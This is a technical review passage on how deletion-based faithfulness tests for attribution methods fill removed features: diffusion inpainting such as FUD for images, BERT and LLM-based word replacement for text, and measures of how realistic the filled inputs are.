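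Their formula for the classifier's output combines many samples from the inpainter, but they do not report how many they drew. They mention averaging as a "possible workaround" when a fill happens to show an object from another class, and note that computation increases linearly with the number of samples. This suggests that the main experiments used a single fill per step.

Even so, they say this fill needs drastically more computation than the others. For their final comparison of attribution methods, they chose a conventional inpainting algorithm from the cv2 software library. It calculates the missing colours from the surrounding pixels without a trained model. *IBO* (2024) applies inpainting to evaluations in histopathology, the study of diseased tissue under a microscope.

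### The FUD algorithm

Zhu and colleagues designed FUD ("faithfulness under the distribution"), a diffusion inpainter for deletion tests. A fill should look like the training data, leave the kept pixels unchanged, and add no new evidence for the class the model predicted. The last requirement separates FUD from ordinary inpainting.

The algorithm starts with noise in the hole and the original pixels everywhere else:

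$$x_T = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot \epsilon$$

It then moves the image towards more realistic ones. The derivation uses a Langevin update, which combines a step uphill with a random disturbance:

$$x_{t-1} = x_t + c\,\nabla \log P(x_t) + \sqrt{2c}\;\epsilon$$

$P(x)$ is the probability density of images in the data, and $c$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla \log P(x_t)$, called the score, gives the direction of small change that most quickly makes the image more typical of the data. Without the random term, every run would move toward the nearest highly typical image.

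Nobody can compute $P$ for photographs, so FUD estimates the score with a trained network. A diffusion model already provides that estimate, because the noise it predicts is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$. In practice, Zhu and colleagues replace the Langevin update with DDIM, a faster sampler that adds no new noise, so the starting noise is the only source of randomness.

After each update, FUD overwrites the kept pixels with their original values:

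$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow M \odot x + (1-M) \odot x_{t-1}$$

In the derivation, this hard constraint is a probability distribution with zero variance, which rules out any image whose kept pixels differ at all from the originals. RePaint also restores the kept pixels at each step, but it adds noise to match the current level, whereas FUD restores them without noise. In the early steps, FUD's network therefore receives clean fragments surrounded by heavy noise, a combination absent from its training. Zhu and colleagues also tried a soft constraint that allows some noise in the kept region, but rejected it because it produced lower-quality images.

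The remaining term pushes the fill away from the predicted class $y$. Leaving aside the constraint on the kept pixels, the update follows

$$\nabla \log P(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t)$$

The first part makes the image more realistic, and the second makes a classifier less confident that it shows $y$. Because the kept pixels return to their original values after every step, only the hole can change. For example, if the kept part of a photograph shows a dog's body, ordinary inpainting might add a head, while the second part pushes the fill to look less like a dog.

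The derivation has a gap at this point. Zhu and colleagues introduce an event, "no new class evidence", whose probability has the opposite gradient to $P(y \mid x_t)$. The natural candidate is $1-p$, where $p$ stands for $P(y \mid x_t)$. However, the algorithm does not use the gradient of $\log(1-p)$. Writing $\ell$ for the log-odds of the class, the two alternatives are

$$-\nabla \log p = -(1-p)\,\nabla \ell \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla \log(1-p) = -p\,\nabla \ell$$

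FUD uses the term on the left. When the class probability is 0.01, this term has 99% of its full strength, while the alternative would have 1%. FUD therefore keeps pushing strongly against the class after nearly all the evidence for it has gone, whether or not that correction is fair. At a probability of 0.99, the strengths are reversed, and FUD hardly pushes at all.

### When the class term acts, and whose gradient it uses

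Ordinary classifiers learn from clean photographs, so their gradients mean little on an image that is still mostly noise. Zhu and colleagues therefore delay the class term until the image is close to the training data. Their descriptions of the delay conflict. With 1,000 steps counted down from $t=1000$ and a threshold of 50, they come to this:

| Where Zhu and colleagues describe it | When the class term acts |
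|---|---|
| Main text | After about the first 5% of the steps, so for roughly 950 steps |
| Appendix on the score function | During the last 5% of the steps, when $t$ is below 50 |
| Pseudocode | From the start until $t$ falls below the threshold, then not at all |

The pseudocode contradicts the reason for delaying the class term, since it applies the term during the noisiest steps and drops it when the image is nearly clean. A reversed inequality would explain this. The appendix fits the stated reason best. It also describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues generated 500 images for each of nine mask sizes and measured how well the classifier's confidence tracked the share of features kept. That measure stayed flat until the class term came on for the last 5% of the steps, then rose sharply. A reimplementation of FUD based on the main text would apply the term in about 19 times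 as many steps as one based on the appendix.

It is also unclear which classifier supplies the gradient. In the derivation and the table of symbols, it is the model under evaluation. Zhu and colleagues even give this as a reason for the delay. A classifier trained to handle noisy images would not need one, but requiring such training would rule out testing arbitrary existing models. Yet the experimental setup lists a separate pretrained classifier, 256x256_classifier.pt, with a guidance strength of 4.0. It also lists a weight for classifier-free guidance, which compares a diffusion model's predictions with and without a label, although the generator in these experiments takes no label. The paper does not reconcile these statements.

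The test would differ depending on which model supplies the gradient. If the gradient comes from the tested model, each model gets its own fills, and the evaluator measures the model on images that an optimiser has adjusted to lower that same model's confidence. If it comes from a separate classifier, the same fills can serve every model, but the filled region may still contain features that the tested model uses as evidence for the class, because two classifiers can rely on different features.

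### Why FUD removes the unimportant features

FUD removes the least relevant features first, so a larger score is better. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for testing only this order. First, keeping just the unimportant features often leaves only uninformative content, such as a few patches of grass in a photograph of a cat. Second, the sampler's class term steers the fill away from the class, so if the important features were removed first, the model's confidence would fall partly because of the fill. A poor attribution could also benefit, because even if the hole covered only grass, the sampler might fill it with a texture that lowers the probability of "cat". When the important features stay, the class term works against the attribution, and confidence can remain high only if the kept pixels hold enough evidence to outweigh the fill's effect.

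Chang and colleagues designed FIDO to search for pixels to keep instead of pixels to remove for a related reason. A classifier with a thousand classes offers many ways to raise the probability of some other class, and adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to fool a model) exploit them. Raising the probability of one particular class is harder, so a search for pixels to keep is less likely to succeed by accident. In their tests, searching for pixels to remove produced more artefacts in the maps.

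Agarwal and Nguyen preferred to search for pixels to remove, because DeepFill is much better at replacing an object than at generating the scene around it. On a zero-filled deletion test on ImageNet, where lower is better, their removal-based variant of meaningful perturbation scored 0.131 and FIDO scored 0.164. The two methods also search for their masks in different ways, so the gap can't be attributed to removal alone. FUD's diffusion model accepts any mask, but it still has to generate most of a scene from a small object when 90% of the pixels are gone.

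Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether important or unimportant features are removed first. For the image-quality measurements, they write that they mask the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, and they explain the smooth confidence curves in terms of important features disappearing. In the captions to the example images and the appendix on the meaning of the score, they describe removing unimportant features. The smooth curves don't show which order was used, since confidence should fall in either case. The scores for the attribution methods presumably follow the definition, because "higher is better" makes sense only if the important features stay. Under that definition, FUD does not measure the effect of removing the top-ranked pixels first.

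### One fill or an average of many

Suppose an evaluator removes a dog's head from a photograph, leaving a furry body. Half of the inpainter's fills show a dog's head, and for these the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. The other half show a sheep's head, and the probability is 0.1. Conditional filling requires the average, 0.5, but an evaluator who draws only one fill will record either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the random seed.

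With $K$ independent fills, the evaluator estimates the average as

$$\hat{F}(x_S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_S, X_k)$$

and its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's output from one fill to the next. In the dog example $\sigma$ is 0.4. For many masks the fills will agree more closely, so 0.2 may be a plausible working figure. The following table uses that value for a test with 10 removal steps and independent fills at each step. It shows only the error from the randomness of the fills.

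| Fills per step | Output at one step | Curve average for one image | Average over 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.063 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

A single fill is too noisy to judge one step of one image. If two attributions of the same image differ by 0.05 in their curve averages, the difference could easily come from the fills. But when results are averaged over 1,000 images, one fill per step leaves an error of only 0.002 because the random errors largely cancel.

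A benchmark usually gains more from extra images than from extra fills per step. Suppose the curve average varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25. Spreading 100,000 fills over 1,000 images, with 10 fills per step, gives the benchmark average a standard error of about 0.008. Spreading them over 10,000 images, with one fill per step, reduces the error to about 0.003. The advantage shrinks when an evaluator compares two attribution methods on the same images, because some of the variation between images cancels out.

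This reasoning holds when the evaluator averages probabilities, but it fails for scores that transform the probability first, such as the log-odds that Chang and colleagues use. If half the fills give a probability of 0.99 and half give 0.20, the average probability is 0.595, and its log-odds are 0.38. Taking the log-odds of each fill first and then averaging gives 1.60. Testing more images does not remove this difference, because a test with one fill per image estimates the average log-odds rather than the log-odds of the average probability. The same problem arises when the evaluator records whether the predicted class has changed.

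Averaging many fills cannot correct a generator's systematic errors. If a model generates dogs' heads too often, a thousand samples will give a precise estimate of the wrong average. Averaging FUD's fills would not recover ordinary conditional filling even with a perfect diffusion model, because the class term deliberately changes which fills are likely. FUD's pseudocode returns one image for each mask. Zhu and colleagues fix the random seed, which makes the fills repeatable but no more representative.

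### The number of generator calls

A benchmark with 1,000 images, 10 removal steps and 10 samples per step needs 100,000 fills for each attribution method. Methods can share hardly any fills because they rank the pixels differently and so produce different masks. Comparing eleven methods, the number in the FUD experiments, would need 1.1 million fills. Classifying the completed images takes little time compared with generating them.

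The table below gives rough times for one attribution method on one GPU. The DeepFill and FUD figures come from published timings. The RePaint figure assumes 0.04 seconds per network run, the rate that FUD's timings imply.

| Generator | Network runs per fill | Time per fill | 1 sample per step | 10 samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFill-v1 | 1 | 0.2 s | 33 minutes | no benefit, since all fills are identical |
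| FUD, 10 sampling steps | 10 | 0.40 s | 1.1 hours | 11 hours |
| FUD, 100 sampling steps | 100 | 4.04 s | 11 hours | 4.7 days |
| RePaint, 200 levels with 10 iterations | 2,000 | about 80 s | 9 days | 93 days |

These figures give only a sense of scale. Agarwal and Nguyen timed DeepFill on a GTX 1080 Ti, a much older GPU than the L40S cards Zhu and colleagues used. The FUD timings are for one image at a time, and batch processing would probably be faster.

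It is also unclear what the FUD timings cover. The main text gives an estimate of a few seconds per image for each masking step, but according to the appendix, 4.04 seconds covers the whole sequence of removals. The table follows the main text. The published experiments used 1,000 images, nine mask sizes, eleven attribution methods and two classifiers, which required 198,000 fills. That would take about nine days on one GPU by the main text's timing, or about one day by the appendix's.

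Using fewer sampling steps is the easiest way to speed up generation. Zhu and colleagues use 100 steps to get stable images and suggest 40 to 60 as a faster setting, which would roughly halve the time. Newer inpainting methods may also help. Some samplers make the fill match the kept pixels by computing gradients through the diffusion network at every step, which can make them slower than training a dedicated inpainter. *Efficient Zero-Shot Inpainting with Decoupled Diffusion Guidance* (2025) proposes a sampler that avoids those gradients. FUD avoids them too, by overwriting the kept pixels, and its class term needs a gradient only through the classifier.

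## How language models fill removed words

A masked language model learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides of each gap. For a single gap, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, so one run gives the whole distribution of possible fills, whereas an image inpainter gives only samples.

### Averaging over every replacement

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used BERT to build an attribution method on this idea. Write $x_{-i}$ for the text $x$ without word $i$. The method scores word $i$ as follows:

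1. Replace the word with the MASK token and run BERT, which gives each vocabulary entry $v$ a probability $p(v \mid x_{-i})$.
2. Put each $v$ into the gap in turn and run the classifier on the completed text.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, with BERT's probabilities as weights.
4. Subtract the log-odds of that average from the log-odds for the original text.

If $f_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$, the average and the score are

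$$\bar{f}_c = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{-i})\, f_c(x_{-i}, v)$$

$$a_i = \log_2 \frac{f_c(x)}{1-f_c(x)} - \log_2 \frac{\bar{f}_c}{1-\bar{f}_c}$$

Input marginalization is conditional filling, not marginal filling as its name suggests, because BERT's probabilities for the removed words depend on the kept words. It averages the classifier's probabilities over the fills before taking the log-odds, which avoids the error that comes from averaging the log-odds of separate fills.

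For example, a sentiment classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the PAD token lowered this to 0.890, although the comma doesn't affect the sentence's sentiment. BERT gave the word "a" a probability of 0.009 in that position, and the classifier's output with "a" was 0.977. BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002, and the output with "not" was 0.457. If all the other candidates left the output at 0.979, the average weighted by BERT's probabilities would be 0.978. The comma would then score about 0.07, compared with 2.5 with PAD.

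BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens (whole words or pieces of words), so the full sum needs 30,522 classifier runs for every word scored. Kim and colleagues tried dropping the unlikely candidates and dividing by the total probability of the rest. They then compared the resulting attributions with those from the full sum:

| Candidates kept | Average number | Correlation with the full sum |
|---|---|---|
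| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 1,000 likeliest | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| The 100 likeliest | 100 | 0.9823 |

A probability threshold works better than a fixed number of words because some positions allow many more words than others. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) nevertheless kept only the ten most likely words, which held 81% of the probability on film reviews, 90% on pairs of sentences and 92% on reading-comprehension passages. On the reviews, average test scores barely changed, but the attributions correlated at only 0.72 with those from the threshold of 0.00001. The shortcut therefore seems adequate for a benchmark average but riskier for explaining one sentence.

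The scores also depend on how well the language model predicts the kind of text being evaluated. In one film review, "film" scored 0.256 and "movie" 0.631 with the standard BERT. With a BERT trained further on reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. A word that BERT can predict with near certainty scores close to zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily, because nearly all the weight in the average then falls on the original text.

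### The parallel proposal

In the same year, Harbecke and Alt proposed a very similar method, OLM, in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020). They were concerned about classifiers that treat broken grammar as a sign of negative sentiment. Such a classifier might label "It's a masterpiece" positive and "It's a" negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would then make that word look important, while deleting words from a negative review would have no effect.

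OLM draws 100 replacements from BERT for each word instead of summing over the vocabulary. The classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across replacements is at most 0.5, and the standard error of the average is at most about 0.05.

OLM also subtracts probabilities, not log-odds. Within a single text, the starting probability is the same for every word, so both measures rank the words in the same order. They can conflict when an evaluator compares or averages scores across texts. Suppose that removing the same word lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.98 in one text and from 0.6 to 0.4 in another. The probability differences are 0.019 and 0.2, but the log-odds differences are 4.35 and 1.17.

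One of Harbecke and Alt's examples is the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled negative. "Forced" scored highly with OLM but not with deletion or UNK replacement. BERT's replacements included "warm" and "beautiful", which made the classifier almost certain the review was positive, and "cold" and "old", which left the label negative. Harbecke and Alt therefore also report the standard deviation across replacements, which shows how much the output depends on the word in that position.

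On the development sets, the average correlation between OLM's scores and deletion scores was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging grammar. Realistic fills clearly change the explanation, most of all for grammar. The correlations do not show which explanation is more faithful.

### From attribution to evaluation

A deletion test can use the same replacement step. Kim and colleagues removed words in order of importance, filled each gap with a word drawn from BERT's distribution, and measured the area under the probability curve. They stopped after removing 20% of the words because BERT was trained to fill gaps in mostly complete sentences and may do worse when more words are missing. As with the caps on image tests, the score therefore depends only on the top 20% of the ranking.

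On 700 film-review sentences, input marginalization scored 0.4972 (lower is better), compared with 0.5170 for attributions based on UNK and 0.5284 for those based on PAD. The margin is small, and the test uses the same BERT as input marginalization. Pham and colleagues found that the order reverses when the test deletes words instead.

Pham and colleagues always insert BERT's top suggestion in their version of the test. This makes the result repeatable, but the classifier's output for the most likely word can differ greatly from its average output over all the possible words, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose BERT gives "good" a probability of 0.3 in "The film was ___" and spreads the other 0.7 over "bad", "boring" and "awful". If the classifier outputs 0.95 for "good" and 0.05 for each of the others, the average is 0.32, but a test that uses the top suggestion records 0.95.

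In *SCENE*, Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024) mask the five words that an attribution ranks highest and replace them with words chosen at random from BERT's top predictions. They repeat this to get ten versions of each text. The score is the average fall in the probability of the original label. They exclude the original word, so the fills no longer follow BERT's distribution, but close synonyms can still appear. In their example, "I love this movie, the cast was great", the words "love" and "great" become "like" and "awesome" in one version and "hate" and "awful" in another.

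Zheng and Pamuksuz's results are hard to interpret. The reviews average 773 words, so five replacements change less than 1% of a typical text. On a convolutional network, no attribution method scored above 0.0005. On a transformer, integrated gradients scored 1.25, but an average difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. In support of the test, they show that its ranking of attributions correlates with agreement with human annotations, but the correlation is 0.87 for the transformer and only 0.13 and 0.14 for the other two networks. Even the 0.87 is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness.

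### Filling many words at once

Computing the exact average quickly becomes impractical as a test removes more words. With 791 candidates per gap, two gaps need about 626,000 classifier runs. Even with only ten candidates per gap, four gaps need 10,000. Tests that remove several words therefore use a single fill or a few samples.

The evaluator must also decide whether to fill the gaps together or one by one. If BERT fills them together, it predicts each word from the kept words alone. For example, if "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely in "She moved to ___ ___ in 2010", BERT gives "New" and "Los" equal probabilities in the first gap, and "York" and "Angeles" equal probabilities in the second. Half of all random fills will then be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

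Filling one gap at a time avoids such mismatches, because BERT sees each new word before it predicts the next. For two words $a$ and $b$ and kept words $x_S$, the two procedures draw from different distributions:

$$\text{together: } p(a \mid x_S)\,p(b \mid x_S) \qquad \text{one by one: } p(a \mid x_S)\,p(b \mid x_S, a)$$

Kim and colleagues use the second formula when they score two words jointly. This formula needs a new BERT run for each gap, and an early mistake can influence every later word. The order of filling would not matter if the probabilities were exact, but BERT's estimates may differ depending on the order. Harbecke and Alt also warn that the language model's error could grow as more words are removed.

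The text's length is fixed in either case because BERT puts exactly one token in each gap. It can't replace "not bad" with "excellent" or leave a gap empty. Unlike deletion, filling every gap with one token keeps the other words in their original positions, but it rules out many natural rewrites. Longer words are also a problem because BERT may split them into several tokens and fill each piece separately. Zheng and Pamuksuz leave such words out of their test, so ranking them highly doesn't improve an attribution's score.

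### When realistic fills helped LIME

Pham and colleagues tested whether filling gaps with BERT improves attributions, both when removing one word at a time and in LIME, which removes about half the words in each altered copy. For LIME they used 1,000 copies per text and put BERT's top suggestion in every gap. Filling the gaps together or one by one gave similar results, though averaging over so many copies may hide mismatches that would matter for a single text.

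They judged each attribution method by removing its highest-ranked words from the training and test texts, training five new classifiers and measuring their average accuracy. Lower accuracy suggests that the method had found more of the useful words. The figures below are accuracy percentages for film reviews. Accuracy on the intact texts was 92.62%.

| Top-ranked words removed | LIME with deletion, retrained on deleted words | LIME with BERT, retrained on deleted words | LIME with deletion, retrained on BERT fills | LIME with BERT, retrained on BERT fills |
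|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.51 | 73.99 | 78.14 | 74.13 |
| 20% | 75.30 | 72.22 | 73.44 | 70.44 |
| 30% | 77.45 | 70.82 | 70.57 | 70.48 |

LIME with BERT did better in all six comparisons, although the last difference is too small to matter. A shared filling rule cannot explain the whole advantage, because the advantage also appears when the retraining test deletes words. But the figures measure new classifiers rather than the original one, as in any retraining test.

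Using BERT to fill removed words did not make LIME's explanations agree better with human judgments. Their overlap with the words human annotators had marked was 0.319 for ordinary LIME and 0.317 with BERT. Training BERT further on film reviews lowered the overlap to 0.313, so BERT's unfamiliarity with the subject was probably not the reason. These results are evidence against the plausibility of the explanations, but they provide little evidence about their faithfulness.

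Replacing single words with realistic fills did not help on either measure. When the retraining test deleted 10% of the words, input marginalization was significantly worse than plain deletion, with an accuracy of 76.22% compared with 74.59% for deletion (lower is better). The other retraining comparisons showed no significant difference. Deletion also agreed better overall with the human annotations on all three datasets.

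The likely reason is that a text missing one word is still close to normal. Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy each kind of removal cost the original classifiers:

| Removal | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| LIME's deletions | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

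Removing one word does little damage, so a better fill can't help much. LIME's copies cause a much larger drop, but part of it comes from losing half the evidence and would remain even with perfect fills. The case for language-model fills should get stronger as a deletion test removes more words, although BERT then has fewer words to base its fills on.

### Models that write from left to right

GPT-style language models, including most current chatbots, predict each token from the tokens before it. They usually have no trained mask token and are poorly suited to filling gaps. In "The film was ___ but I loved it", such a model would choose the missing word without seeing "but I loved it".

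One option is to fill the removed words using a masked language model. In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) use RoBERTa to replace a random 30% of the tokens and record how much the left-to-right model's probability for its next token falls. They repeat this with different random sets to build up a score for each token. ReAGent is an attribution method, though, and Zhao and Shan evaluate it with fixed values instead, setting token vectors to zero at random.

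In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead train left-to-right models as editors. They add two special tokens, one that marks a gap and one that marks where the editor's output starts. For each training example, they hide between 5% and 50% of the tokens, then append the text's label, the start token and the original text. The editor therefore has the words on both sides of a gap as context before it generates any text. They train three editors this way, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6 billion parameters.

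The evaluation uses an editor to try to change the prediction of the model under test:

1. Record the model's predicted label and its second choice.
2. Rank the tokens by how much they favour the prediction over the second choice.
3. Mask the top 10% and ask the editor for a text that fits the second label.
4. Run the model on the new text. If its prediction has not changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

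The score is the average percentage masked when the label changes or the test reaches its limit, so lower is better. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh applied the test to two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each task and one tuned to follow general instructions. They used 200 texts from each of three datasets.

A text counted as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original texts. For the instruction-tuned model on film reviews, 0.7% to 10.9% of the edited texts were out of distribution, depending on the editor and attribution method. When UNK replaced the removed words, at least 97% were. For the fine-tuned model, the share was at most 3.4% under every filling rule, so the editors' advantage in realism appeared only for the instruction-tuned model.

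With the fine-tuned model and the smallest editor, an attribution based on gradient size scored 33.5% on film reviews, against 44.6% for a random ranking. The editor changed the label in 67.5% of texts with the attribution and 22.5% with the random ranking. If every failure counts as 50%, successful edits needed about 26% masking in both cases. The attribution therefore improved the score almost entirely because the editor changed the label in more texts. For the instruction-tuned model on news articles, no attribution consistently beat the random ranking.

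This test measures something different from ordinary deletion because the editor is given a target label. Filling a position can change the prediction even if the original word there carried no evidence. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing a comma with "not" lowered the positive probability from 0.979 to 0.457. FUD, the image inpainter designed for deletion tests, also steers its fills away from the predicted class, but it keeps the important pixels, so the steering works against the attribution. This test removes the important words first, so steering helps produce the result that counts as success.

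The editor writes out the whole text again, so it isn't limited to one token per gap as BERT is, but this format doesn't guarantee that it copies the kept words exactly. An evaluator would need to check those words, since changing them could also flip the label.

### Large language models as fillers

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model, to write 20 altered copies of each text for LIME in a single request. The model must copy the kept words exactly. Ten of the copies are meant to preserve the classifier's label and ten to change it. For the ten meant to change the label, the prompt forbids synonyms of important masked words.

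Mihaila and colleagues compared the explanations with human annotations on 150 texts. They used a ranking score on which 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance:

| Task | LIME with deletion | LIME with free paraphrases | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.510 | 0.439 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.480 | 0.627 |
| Grammar | 0.255 | 0.391 | 0.598 |

A free paraphrase can change vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the method's poor results are consistent with the argument for leaving the kept words unchanged. The paraphrasing method also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate speech texts, probably because of safety filters.

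LIME-LLM changes more than the realism of the fills, which may explain why its gains seem to conflict with Pham and colleagues' finding that BERT did not bring LIME closer to human annotations. It also steers half of the fills towards another label and preferentially masks words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. Ordinary LIME was also a weak baseline, doing worse than chance on two tasks. The choice of filler mattered too, since using GPT-4.1 reduced LIME-LLM's score on film reviews from 0.681 to 0.578.

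A deletion test could use the rule about exact copying, but neither instruction about labels would suit it. Fills that preserve the label would restore the evidence the test is meant to remove, and fills that change it would add evidence for another class.

Several 2026 evaluations of attributions for large language models still use fixed values. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-ranked tokens with whitespace, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets their vectors to zero. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations use a baseline token to keep the length or tokenization stable.

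*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identifies a problem that better fills would not solve. In the random zeroing test that Zhao and Shan use, a token's attribution score sets its chance of being kept or removed. Methods with higher average scores therefore keep more words in one half of the test and remove more in the other, which can improve their results even if their rankings are no better. The paper corrects this by raising each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over all $m$ tokens matches a common target $\pi$:

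$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

All methods then keep the same expected share of words. A test that fills the gaps with a language model would need the same correction if it chose the words to remove in this way.

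## How realistic the filled inputs are and how much they remove

In a deletion test, a filling rule should remove the evidence in the deleted region and leave an input that the model can process normally, so that the output reflects the evidence in the kept features. The fixed fills that Picard and colleagues tested achieved one of these aims at the expense of the other. Generative infilling is meant to achieve both, but the same result can count as success on one published measure and failure on another.

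### Removing birds from photographs

Agarwal and Nguyen ran the most direct test of removal. They took 1,000 photographs from 52 bird classes in ImageNet, used a segmentation network to outline each bird, and filled the outline in four ways. Then they ran Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, on the results. If the fill has removed the bird, the classifier should rarely name the right species.

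They also compared each filled image with its original using two metrics. MS-SSIM compares the structure of two images at several levels of detail and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS is the distance between a neural network's internal representations of the two images, so identical images score 0.

| Fill | Correctly classified | MS-SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
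| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 | 2.423 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 | 3.186 |
| Inpainting (DeepFill-v1) | 8.9% | 0.707 | 3.208 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 | 3.639 |

With 1,000 images, the standard errors on these accuracies are at most about 1.4 percentage points, so the order of the four fills is unlikely to be due to chance. Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that inpainting removes the bird's distinguishing features better than blur or grey. In their summary, they describe blurred and greyed-out objects as three times more recognisable than inpainted ones, but the ratio is three only for blur and 1.5 for grey.

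Noise did best on all three measures, although it is the least realistic of the four fills and leaves the bird's outline visible. Its low accuracy may come from lost evidence or from the unfamiliar speckle, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

The lowest accuracy is not necessarily the right one, because a good fill should leave the information in the background usable. Open water, for example, suits a pelican better than a woodpecker. A classifier that knew only that a picture showed one of these 52 birds would be right about 2% of the time, and one that could also use the background might do better. Some of the 8.9% accuracy after inpainting may therefore come from the background, and some may come from traces of the bird. The 4.4% accuracy after noise may be too low.

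A photograph of a freight car in the same paper shows how far a fill can lower the output without hiding the object. The classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowered it to 0.391. Greying out segments of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The probability fell less when Agarwal and Nguyen inpainted the same areas, so the grey fill evidently had an effect of its own, beyond removing what the background contributed.

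The bird test also has DeepFill replace one object with scenery, which it does well, so the 8.9% may not apply to deletion tests that remove scattered pixels or most of the image.

### Telling filled images from real ones

Zhu and colleagues tested realism with an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar an input is. They define "out of distribution" relative to the model under evaluation, so a fill may look odd to people and still count as familiar. Their detector uses the energy score. If $z_c(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for class $c$ on image $x$, the energy in its basic form is

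$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c} e^{z_c(x)}$$

Large raw scores give a low energy. Familiar images usually have lower energies than unfamiliar ones, so a high energy is a sign of an unfamiliar input.

Zhu and colleagues use the AUROC to summarise how well the detector separates filled images from real photographs. The AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen filled image as less familiar than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a realistic fill should score close to 0.5.

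The table compares FUD, the paper's diffusion inpainter, with zero-filled insertion and deletion. It also includes two protocols from the appendix, ROAD and one from Gevaert and colleagues. ROAD fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise.

| Evaluation | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.8974 | 0.8784 |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 0.7690 | 0.6675 |
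| ROAD | 0.7123 | 0.7584 |
| FUD | 0.6863 | 0.6450 |

FUD's images are harder to detect than zero-filled ones. When set to recognise 95% of one group on ResNet-50, the detector misclassified 36% of the other group under insertion and deletion and 83% under FUD, compared with the 95% expected from guessing.

An AUROC of 0.69 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The detector picks out the filled image in about 69 of every 100 random pairs. Compared with zero filling, FUD reduces the detector's advantage over guessing by roughly half on ResNet-50 and by about 62% on the transformer. Zhu and colleagues write that even extreme fills stay in distribution for the model, but they give one AUROC per model and do not break it down by mask size. An image with 10% of its pixels replaced is probably much harder to detect than one with 90% replaced.

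Diffusion also adds less than the main comparison suggests. Without a trained generator, ROAD achieves almost 90% of FUD's improvement over zero filling on ResNet-50. ROAD's advantage only partly carries over to the transformer, where the protocol from Gevaert and colleagues comes closest to FUD.

The energy score has a further weakness as a measure of realism, because it depends on how strongly the classifier recognises something in the image. Suppose an inpainter replaces a dog with a natural-looking lawn. If the classifier has no class for lawns, all its raw scores may be low, and the detector may flag the picture as unfamiliar even though it is realistic. If the inpainter paints the dog back instead, the raw scores rise and the detector treats the picture as familiar. A better energy score could therefore reflect either a more realistic fill or a less complete removal.

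### Closeness to the original photograph

Zhu and colleagues also report seven image-quality measures. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, which compares two images pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10} \text{MSE}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. FUD scored 25.20 on PSNR and 0.75 on SSIM, while zero-filled insertion and deletion scored 10.49 and 0.27. In the main comparison FUD was best on all seven measures. In the appendix, ROAD and the protocol from Gevaert and colleagues score slightly or clearly higher on MS-SSIM, with 0.783 and 0.859 against FUD's 0.780.

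All seven scores are comparisons with a reference image. Zhu and colleagues do not name the reference, but it is almost certainly the original photograph, because they describe the scores as belonging to an "image pair", praise FUD's fills as almost indistinguishable from the originals when at least half the features remain, and separately measure each fill's distance from the original. With 10% of the image masked, that distance falls from about 80, when the hole contains noise, to below 5 at the end. They take this to confirm that the method adds no distortion.

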